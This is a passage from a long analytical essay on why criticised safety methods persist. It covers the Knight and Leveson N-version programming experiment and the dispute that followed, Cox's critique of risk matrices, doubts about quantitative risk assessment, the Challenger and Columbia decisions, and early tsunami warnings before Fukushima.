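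Two classic accounts of resistance within science suggest why this happens. *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), by the sociologist Bernard Barber, argued that scientists resist findings for reasons besides the evidence, including their existing theories, their ideas about proper method and the standing of the person making the claim. Lord Kelvin, for example, could not accept Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism because he could not make a mechanical model of it. A year later, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian Thomas Kuhn described most research as puzzle-solving within a shared framework, or paradigm. He argued that scientists do not give up a paradigm over a result it cannot explain until they have another to replace it. Kuhn thought this partly healthy, since a field that changed its tools at every anomaly would never find out what they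 could do. Keeping a criticised method is therefore not unreasonable in itself, and it matters more whether the profession goes on making the claims that the critic refuted.

### What the vote was supposed to achieve

Running three copies of one program gives little protection against mistakes in the code, because the copies tend to fail on the same input. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed that separate teams each write the program from the same specification. A computer would run all the versions and use the answer that most of them gave.

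Suppose there are three versions, each of which fails on one input in 1,000. The majority is wrong only if at least two fail together, and there are three possible pairs. If the failures are independent, the chance is about

3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000003

or three in a million, more than 300 times better than one program. As with the two cooling pumps, a small share of common failures would remove most of this benefit.

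Multiplying the failure rates of separate software versions was attractive because it seemed to make testing practical. American aviation regulators want failures of critical systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and testing one program for a billion hours would take over 100,000 years. But if two versions fail independently, each needs a failure rate of only about one in 30,000 hours, which engineers could check in a few years. Butler and Finelli later objected in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such extreme levels, because that would also require an infeasibly long test.

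### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

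The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided only about 127 times. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level that Knight and Leveson reported.

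Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities.

Voting still made the system about 18 times more reliable. A single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, the vote would have failed about once in a million if their failures had been independent. That would have made the system more than 600 times more reliable.

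A theory published in 1985 by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee shows why keeping programmers apart does not make their programs fail independently. Programmers who never influence each other can still find the same things difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, every program has a 10% chance of failing on each of them, and none fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 100 in a million, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates gives one in a million.

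### The objections and the reply

Nearly all the published criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered it in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis's main objection was that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" rather than N-version programming as UCLA practised it. He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition, and that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had reported failure rates. This answered the charge of poor quality but left open whether a stricter process would leave fewer shared faults, which nobody had yet tested in a controlled experiment.

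Joseph called 200 acceptance tests "completely unacceptable" for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that life-critical software would need more tests, but explained that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 cases only screened entries to the experiment. They added that more testing might not help, since a programmer and a tester can overlook the same thing.

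Joseph also objected to their definition of failure. They had counted a failure whenever a majority of versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could have noticed. They answered that producing no answer is also a failure, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Whether this is right depends on the system. The 1986 paper described Swedish railway software that safely turns the signals red when two programs disagree, but an aircraft in flight often has no equivalent safe response.

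The critics also said that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, noting that its specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 in UCLA's latest study. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards. The longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for diversity, and the UCLA team admitted in its own report that one part was "overspecified".

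Avizienis pointed out that his programmers had worked in pairs for a summer on full-time pay, while Knight and Leveson's were doing a class project. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why this should prevent shared errors, and both experiments had used students. In their own experiment, a program written by a Californian with more than ten years of professional programming experience had failures that coincided with those of a program written by a Virginia student with none.

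Finally, the critics claimed that UCLA had obtained different results. In UCLA's six-program study, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no evidence that UCLA had tested independence. A NASA-led team that included Kelly had tested it on 20 other programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to the reply, that team reached the same conclusion as the 1986 paper.

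On this last point the proponents were resisting the critique. They kept saying that their results contradicted the experiment, even after the experimenters had corrected them privately, without doing the analysis that could have shown a contradiction. Their suspicion that the experimenters wanted to do more than test a statistical assumption was more reasonable. In their reply, the experimenters insist that the failure of independence was the paper's only conclusion, but the paper had also advised engineers to defer using the technique in crucial systems. Their manuscript attaches no further condition to this advice, while the wording quoted in 1990 limits it to systems whose reliability analysis assumed independence.

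### How engineers use the technique now

Bishop, who had run experiments on the technique himself, thought Knight and Leveson had done the whole field a service (*Review of Software Design Diversity*, 1995). But he also thought their test problem was "something of a worst case", because many of its outputs combine several conditions with an OR, so a mistake in one condition stays hidden unless all the others are false. If that happens for one input in 50, mistakes in both programs show up only on those same inputs. Coincident failures are then about 50 times more common than multiplying the two programs' failure rates would predict, even if the underlying mistakes are independent. The 1986 result was real, but a different problem might have produced a smaller excess of coincident failures.

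Later experiments also gave the proponents some support. In one that used a tighter version of the UCLA process, the average three-version system was about 13 times more reliable than a single program before the final round of testing. In the NASA experiment, where misunderstandings of the specification produced many near-identical faults, the average three-version system was only four times more reliable. Better management of the process reduced shared faults, but independence still could not be safely assumed.

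*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes how two aircraft makers have used diverse software. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, each with separate control and monitoring software, which makes four different programs. Airbus wrote each to the strictest standard then available and treated the differences as an extra precaution. Boeing had separate teams write software for the 777, but most of the diversity came from using three kinds of processor and compiler. On an earlier Boeing project, the teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The current civil aviation standard, DO-178C, also treats diverse software as additional protection, because engineers usually cannot measure how different two versions are.

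The critique therefore succeeded on the most important point, because engineers stopped relying on multiplying failure probabilities, though they kept the diversity. Cost also limited the technique, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as confined to niche, high-assurance uses.

AI systems that write code have now made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Among 48 accepted programs, failures coincided on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131, which they present as strong evidence for the technique. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for most of this improvement.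 Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173.

### A matrix that ranks risks backwards

A risk matrix sorts hazards by likelihood and severity and gives each combination a rating. Organisations use it to decide what to fix first. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that the ratings can be worse than useless. A small matrix is enough to see the problem. Suppose losses range up to $10 million:

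| | Loss below $5 million | Loss above $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance above 50% a year | Medium | High |
| Chance below 50% a year | Low | Medium |

Hazard A has a 65% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and hazard C has a 10% chance of causing a $6.5 million loss. Both rate "medium" on the matrix, and each has an expected loss of $650,000 a year. Hazard B has a 40% chance of causing a $3.5 million loss. It rates "low", although its expected loss is $1.4 million a year. A manager who follows the matrix will deal with A and C before B.

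All three hazards lie on a line where the chance falls steadily as the loss rises. Any hazard on that line rated "medium" has a smaller expected loss than any rated "low", so a manager who used the matrix to choose between one of each would always be wrong and would do better tossing a coin. Cox's proof applies when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is a common pattern. He also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

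Defenders can answer that in many real matrices, each category covers a factor of ten. If the rating is the sum of the likelihood and severity category numbers, a hazard may be rated one step above another that is up to ten times worse, but ratings two steps apart are always in the right order. This limits ranking errors, provided that people choose the categories correctly. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, doubts that they do, and thinks matrices allow too much subjectivity to add any real value.

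Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and careful explanation, rather than abolishing them. Four years later the US Department of Defense issued a new edition of its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which requires contractors to use its matrix unless officials approve a tailored one.

### Whether quantitative risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment, also called quantitative risk assessment, has a much stronger theoretical basis than the matrix, but this does not establish that it predicts accidents or improves decisions. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, searched for evidence on three claims about the method.

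The strongest claim was that the total is accurate enough to support decisions such as whether a plant meets a safety target. The critics judged this false. A method can be called accurate only if different teams get similar answers from the same information, and in benchmark exercises like the ammonia one, teams' answers often differed by more than a factor of 1,000 and sometimes by a factor of a million. The method, as those teams practised it, therefore could not be relied on for an accurate total, though this does not show that every assessment is wrong.

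A weaker claim is that the effort of putting numbers on risks makes systems safer than cheaper, non-numerical analysis would. Rae and colleagues found this plausible but untested. Practitioners believe they benefit, but nobody had compared similar projects with and without the numbers. The weakest claim, that the method does some good, was also plausible but would hardly justify such an expensive technique. In a 2017 review, Floris Goerlandt, Nima Khakzad and Genserik Reniers still found much less research on the validity of these assessments than on their use.

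George Apostolakis, a leading defender of quantification, argued in 2004 that it helps engineers set priorities, combine knowledge from different disciplines and find where they are most uncertain. His case did not depend on the totals. Miller disputes that quantification helps set priorities in oil and gas plants. Data on large leaks are so scarce that the uncertainty in each item's leak rate can exceed the differences between items, so analysts cannot reliably tell which equipment is worst. He also reports that companies have replaced bolted pipe joints with welded ones to lower the calculated risk, although bolted joints make it easier to isolate and maintain safety equipment.

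Defenders also distinguish good assessments from bad ones, much as Avizienis distinguished proper N-version programming from what Knight and Leveson had tested. The distinction is legitimate only if someone can tell them apart in advance. Otherwise no evidence can count against the method, because every failure can be blamed on bad practice. Rae and colleagues therefore drew up a graded list of flaws for reviewers to look for, starting with not describing a report's sources, scope or methods. They described the list as a hypothesis that needed testing.

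### Why the methods survive

People's investment in their own skills explains some of the reaction to Knight and Leveson, since the attacks came from the group that had invented the technique, as Barber would have expected. But expertise in a method does not always prevent people from doubting it. Kelly also joined the NASA study that confirmed the result, and Miller gave up quantitative assessment after ten years of practising it and developing its models.

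Standards better explain why risk matrices remain in use, since a contractor who must submit one gains little from reading Cox's critique. Custom can also keep a method in use when no rule requires it. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable but does not require them to calculate probabilities. Yet when Miller switched to written arguments, his peers, his managers and the regulator all wanted him to justify dropping the calculation. He says the written arguments saved money and revealed more ways to reduce risk, but he had no control group either.

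Kuhn's point about replacements fits quantitative assessment best, because a government that must decide whether a reactor is safe enough needs some estimate of the total risk. Rae and colleagues conceded that they could not tell people to stop making such estimates. The point fits risk matrices less well, because an organisation with estimates of likelihood and loss can multiply them, as in the example above, without first sorting them into boxes. Knight and Leveson suggested that money spent on extra versions of a program might do more good if spent on testing or mathematical verification, but most of the experiments did not include that comparison.

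The lack of feedback probably matters most, because it lets the other causes persist. An accident-free record puts only a loose upper limit on the chance of a rare accident. A plant with a true chance of one in 1,000 a year has a 96% chance of running for 40 years without an accident, and its owner would then conclude that the analysts had done well even if they had put the annual chance at one in a million. Knight and Leveson had to create this feedback themselves by running a million test cases, which they thought equivalent to about 20 years of operation. No comparable experiment has tested whether organisations that use risk matrices have fewer accidents.

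### Whether an imperfect analysis is better than none

Practitioners often answer critics by saying that an imperfect analysis is better than none. Rae and colleagues largely agreed, and believed that quantitative assessment, done well, probably helps people design safer systems. This answer holds when the analysis leads people to look for faults they would otherwise have missed. For example, comparing the outputs of several programs during testing has found as many faults as more laborious methods.

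But the answer assumes that the analysis does no harm, and Cox's matrix shows that it can. Voting can too. Bishop considered the pessimistic case in which all faulty versions share the same fault. If a proportion p of versions has no fault, the chance that at least two out of three are faultless is

p² × (3 − 2p)

When 90% of versions are faultless, a majority vote of three is about a quarter as likely to be wrong as a single program is to be faulty. At 50% the two are equally risky. In the 1986 experiment only six of the 27 programs never failed. At that rate a majority of three would be faultless only 13% of the time, compared with 22% for a single program. The actual votes did much better because many of the programs' faults were different. An engineer could not have known that from the theory alone and would have had to run the programs.

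## Organisational incentives and the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned NASA that the joints might not seal in the cold weather forecast for the launch.

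An organisation can fail to use such a warning because it never reaches the people who decide. It may also reach them in a form that they discount under their own rules, or they may understand it and go ahead anyway. Better reporting channels help with the first failure, but not when managers have understood the danger and accepted it.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

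Engineers disagreed with each other, though. For main engine failures alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the probability at one in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engines and boosters, said one in 300, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the managers' figure to safety studies that NASA needed before a shuttle could carry Galileo, a plutonium-powered spacecraft. The contractor for the earliest study found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee overseeing the work thought that record was out of date and chose a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each booster, with one in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, working for the Air Force, used the record to estimate a rate of about one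 in 100 and complained that the earlier study had disregarded its own data. In its own 1985 analysis, NASA rated a fracture in a booster's case or joints as "remote", which a table in the same study equated with one in 100,000.

NASA had some reason to expect a lower failure rate than the historical average, since it designed and inspected the shuttle more carefully than an uncrewed rocket. Feynman agreed that special care might bring a booster's failure rate below one in 100, but thought one in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each shuttle also had two boosters, which increased the risk per flight. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, still told Congress that one in 1,000 was "probably a little pessimistic". He put the risk at one in 100,000, a target rather than a measured rate, and called it "our design objective".

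The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The probability of at least two losses was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of one loss in 100 flights was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was right. The risk changed as NASA modified the shuttle, so the record cannot confirm the engineers' figure exactly, but it is close to conclusive evidence against the managers'.

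### What the engineers knew about the joint

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments. At ignition, pressure bent the metal and widened the gap the rings had to fill. If the first ring failed within about 170 milliseconds, the second could probably take over, but this became less likely between then and about 330 milliseconds. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He feared that the cold would delay the first ring's sealing until the second might no longer work as a backup.

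Boisjoly's main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then. Gas had got past the first ring on both boosters and left grease "jet black" along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F (24°C) in October 1985, but Boisjoly had inspected the parts himself and thought the damage much milder. Since that month he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying unsuccessfully to get data on how well cold rings spring back.

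### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, arranged a teleconference between the company's engineers in Utah and NASA's managers. He told his colleagues that the recommendation should be an engineering decision, not a management one. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening from testimony.

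The main call began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers presented about 14 charts, some handwritten, on earlier damage, tests and the likely effect of cold. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, supported them. Somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the existing data.

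George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule. Test results also supported his position, since a full-scale ring had sealed twice at 30°F. But he later conceded to the commission that the tests had used a laboratory device rather than an actual joint.

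At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Back on the line, Kilminster recommended launching. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked for other comments, and nobody objected.

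Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly, but the night before the launch, the burden of proof was reversed. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his vote, remembered it the same way: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he had noticed the reversal only several days later. Engineers could not honestly have met this standard. As Feynman pointed out at the hearing, five of the joints held in the launch that destroyed Challenger, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

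### What the flight records could have shown

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a reanalysis of 23 launches before the accident. Participants in the telephone discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which took place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious trend. The trend appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights below 65°F had heat damage in these joints, but only three of the 19 warmer ones did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about one in 250. The University of Waterloo has used the case to teach students about the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

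The statisticians estimated that at the launch temperature of 31°F, the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13%. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that to about 2%. The 13% is rough because they extended a trend to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and they already knew which part had failed. But it shows how much the burden of proof mattered. A 13% risk is far too high if the contractor must show that a launch is safe, but it isn't enough if the engineers must show that the launch will fail, since the joints will probably hold.

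A rough estimate would also have justified a delay. IEEE Spectrum values the lost shuttle at $3 billion, so reducing the risk by 11 percentage points was worth about $330 million, not counting the crew's lives. Even a manager who gave the engineers a one-in-20 chance of being right about the cold should have been willing to pay $16 million to wait.

Nobody on the call had done this analysis, although it needed only the existing flight records. The managers therefore rejected the judgement of the people who had handled the damaged parts, rather than a statistical proof, after asking those people for numbers they did not have.

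### Where the warning stopped

Thiokol's warning never reached the most senior officials. Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters, the shuttle programme manager Arnold Aldrich and the launch director Gene Thomas all testified that they had not known of it. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to say that they might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but they did not mention the O-rings. The Rogers Commission also found that Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of earlier O-ring damage, for six flights in a row without the three officials' knowledge. The O-ring problem appeared nowhere in several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight. Thomas told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, although that was easy to say after the accident.

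When the engineers' warning reached Marshall, Mulloy pointed out that NASA required the booster's propellant to average at least 40°F and that it was at 55°F. McDonald called this reading of the rule "asinine". He argued that such a large mass of propellant insulates itself so well that several hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees, while the rings, near the surface, would freeze. NASA had no rule about the temperature of the joint, so Mulloy could treat the engineers' concern as a dispute over interpretation, which his own office was entitled to settle.

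Thiokol's managers come closest to having understood the warning and overridden it, since they had heard the engineers' case twice and had based their initial recommendation on it. The commission concluded that they changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had influenced him much, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Lund's testimony supports a reading between these two accounts. He said that NASA's reaction had changed what he thought he had to prove, but he did not say that he had decided the launch was dangerous and approved it anyway.

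### Schedule pressure or normalization of deviance

The commission's report encouraged many readers to believe that managers under pressure to launch had broken safety rules and knowingly risked the crew's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers choose misconduct when they calculate that they will gain more than they lose. She had expected to find the same thing, but the original documents in the National Archives showed her "something completely different", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She told the Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was an official procedure for flying with a known problem.

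Vaughan's explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept as normal a fault that its rules once treated as a danger. The designers had not expected the O-rings to erode at all. When erosion appeared, engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and approved the next flight. That set a precedent, so later erosion no longer counted as a surprise, and each safe return made slightly worse damage acceptable. Because engineers always compared new damage with the last flight rather than the original design, nobody had to decide to take a large risk.

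Several facts support her account of the years before the launch. Boisjoly himself had been willing to keep flying within the range of past experience, and he told the commission what his "comfort basis" for this had been. The commission also thought that neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's had believed the damage was critical. NASA's managers were willing to postpone a launch, and had done so earlier on the 27th because of crosswinds, a danger that their rules recognised.

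Vaughan's argument that managers were following rules is harder to accept for the night before the launch. Aldrich testified that NASA's requirements obliged Marshall to report critical problems to him. Mulloy thought this problem was not critical and that his office had resolved it. Both men could claim to be applying the rules, because years of accepted erosion had changed what counted as critical. But a two-hour argument with a contractor that had just advised against launching was new. Schedule pressure explains more of what happened that night. Mulloy was worried about waiting until April, and Thiokol reversed itself within half an hour of learning that its customer was unhappy.

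Feynman compared different parts of the shuttle and found the same drift in standards in the main engines. American civil aviation rules counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a broken one. Standards for the flight software had not declined, even though the same agency produced it under the same launch schedule. A separate group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and everyone took any error found at that stage very seriously. Pressure alone therefore did not lower standards everywhere. They held where people outside the development team were responsible for finding faults, although managers had recently suggested cutting those tests to save money.

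Feynman left open whether managers believed their estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of failure. He wrote that they might have quoted it to keep government money coming, or might sincerely have believed it because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The two explanations are compatible, because an organisation that depends on an optimistic figure for its funding has little reason to check it, and its staff may then come to believe it. Both the Nixon White House and Congress had been sceptical of the shuttle in the early 1970s, and NASA had promised them something as safe and routine as an airliner. A retired NASA propulsion director told IEEE Spectrum that some of his colleagues "began to confuse desire with reality".

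### What the Columbia inquiry added

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return on 1 February 2003, killing seven more astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described the same sequence that had occurred with the O-rings. The original design did not allow for foam debris, but foam had struck the shuttle so often that NASA treated it as a maintenance problem and labelled new strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers declined to classify it as an anomaly. They set the deadline for fixing the problem to fall after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

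This apparently strong confirmation of Vaughan's theory is not independent, because she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The facts in that chapter still help to separate the explanations. Before Challenger, Thiokol's engineers had expressed growing concern in a series of documents. The board looked for similar documents about foam and found none. During Columbia's flight some engineers did raise concerns, which managers set aside, but in the preceding years there had been no comparable warnings for managers to suppress. The second accident also happened under different administrators and after many reforms, which makes it hard to blame a few reckless individuals.

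The Columbia board cited both culture and schedule pressure. It found that schedule pressure had returned, this time to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and that budget cuts had undone many of the changes made after Challenger. Engineers spent their limited time on problems already labelled serious, so the attention they gave the foam depended on how it had been labelled.

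In one of his best-known comparisons, Feynman wrote that a successful flight with damaged rings was no more reassuring than surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. The board rejected the comparison, replying that a player of Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff thought each launch safe. This is a fair point about the staff's state of mind, but Feynman's point about evidence still holds. Even if one shuttle flight in 25 ended in disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

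### Rayner's four strategies

The anthropologist Steve Rayner studied how institutions protect the simplified picture of the world they need in order to act. In *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012), he named four strategies for keeping contrary information out: denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement. NASA's history provides good examples of three of them.

*Denial* means refusing to acknowledge the information. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home was below 5%. A former NASA safety officer told IEEE Spectrum that the agency's head feared the harm that publicity about such a number could cause, and disbanded the effort. NASA then "studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment, which left it with little of the data it later needed for the shuttle. Six successful landings showed that the estimate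 was far too pessimistic, so NASA was right to doubt it, but the agency also gave up the method without finding out what had gone wrong with the calculation.

*Dismissal* means acknowledging information but rejecting it as faulty or irrelevant. One committee dismissed the failure record of earlier rockets, objecting that some of the motors were 10 to 20 years old. Dismissal can be reasonable, since old data can mislead, but the committee's objection stopped being adequate in 1983, when the Air Force's contractor reanalysed the record and still got a failure rate of about one in 100.

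*Displacement* means managing a model of a problem instead of the problem itself. NASA had a formula for predicting how much rubber the hot gas would erode. Feynman found that it was fitted to scattered data, in which actual erosion ranged from half the predicted amount to twice that amount. In a separate test, technicians cut into a ring, and it still sealed until the cut was three times as deep as the worst erosion from the January 1985 flight. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Although the bridge is still standing, it was not designed to crack, so the remaining two thirds of the beam are not a safety margin.

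*Diversion* means setting up an activity that draws attention away from the issue, and the record contains no clear example of it. Thiokol and Marshall had a joint task force on the seals in 1985, which may have reassured managers that someone was dealing with the problem while flights continued. But its members were trying to fix the joint, and some of them became the strongest critics of the launch.

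### What happened to the engineers who objected

Nobody seems to have threatened the engineers during the teleconference. Hardy testified that everyone was free to speak, and Boisjoly did not claim otherwise. Boisjoly said he was silent at the end because he had made his case and managers had the right to decide. McDonald went on arguing after the call and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. His listeners told him it was not his concern.

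After the accident, Thiokol penalised the engineers who had warned about the joint. By then they had described the teleconference to investigators, and everyone accepted that the joint was defective. McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission in May 1986 that Thiokol had taken them off their previous work. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his job. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

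McDonald's recovery depended on public hearings and a sympathetic Congress, and an engineer who objects to a launch that then succeeds will have neither. Boisjoly remained a critic, complaining in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had properly reconsidered how it assessed risk. His treatment may have discouraged later engineers from writing memos like his, which would help explain why the Columbia board found none about foam. But the board's account does not link the two, and its own explanation, that foam strikes had come to seem routine, would be enough on its own to account for the missing memos.

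## Warnings before Fukushima and defences of risk assessment after it

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactors shut down, and diesel generators started up to keep the fuel cool. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 15 metres high swept over the site, which stands 10 metres above the sea, and flooded most of the generators and switchgear. Over the next few days the fuel in three reactors melted.

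NASA had recorded many foam strikes before it lost Columbia, but the accident board found no documents in which engineers voiced growing concern about them, as Thiokol's engineers had about the O-rings. Investigators of the Fukushima accident found a series of warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, including one in the files of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO still denied that it could have anticipated the flood.

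### The warnings

In 1997 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned in the Japanese magazine *Kagaku* of what he called a "nuclear earthquake disaster", in which an earthquake cuts off a plant's outside power, the backup power fails, and the core melts while the surrounding region is already in ruins. His main example was the Hamaoka plant, south-west of Tokyo. Advisers to the local prefecture replied that such a failure was inconceivable because plants had several layers of protection. They also said that Ishibashi was unknown among nuclear engineers, which did not address his argument.

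Haruki Madarame, an engineering professor, testified in 2007 for the operator of the Hamaoka nuclear plant that engineers could never build anything if they allowed for every combination of failures, such as two emergency generators failing at once. He was right, but this only justifies ignoring very unlikely combinations, and one flood can easily disable two generators. Madarame later headed Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission. *In the shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) recounts that after the Fukushima accident he criticised TEPCO for denying that it could have foreseen the flood.

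The next warning came from the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. In July 2002 it concluded that a "tsunami earthquake", which raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest, could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any one stretch. The nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate what this meant for Fukushima. TEPCO objected that no such earthquake had ever happened there, and NISA dropped the matter. TEPCO had some grounds for doubt, since seismologists disagreed about the evaluation and the Headquarters later graded its confidence in this part of it as fairly low. The company kept using a Japan Society of Civil Engineers method that gave a maximum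 wave of 5.7 metres.

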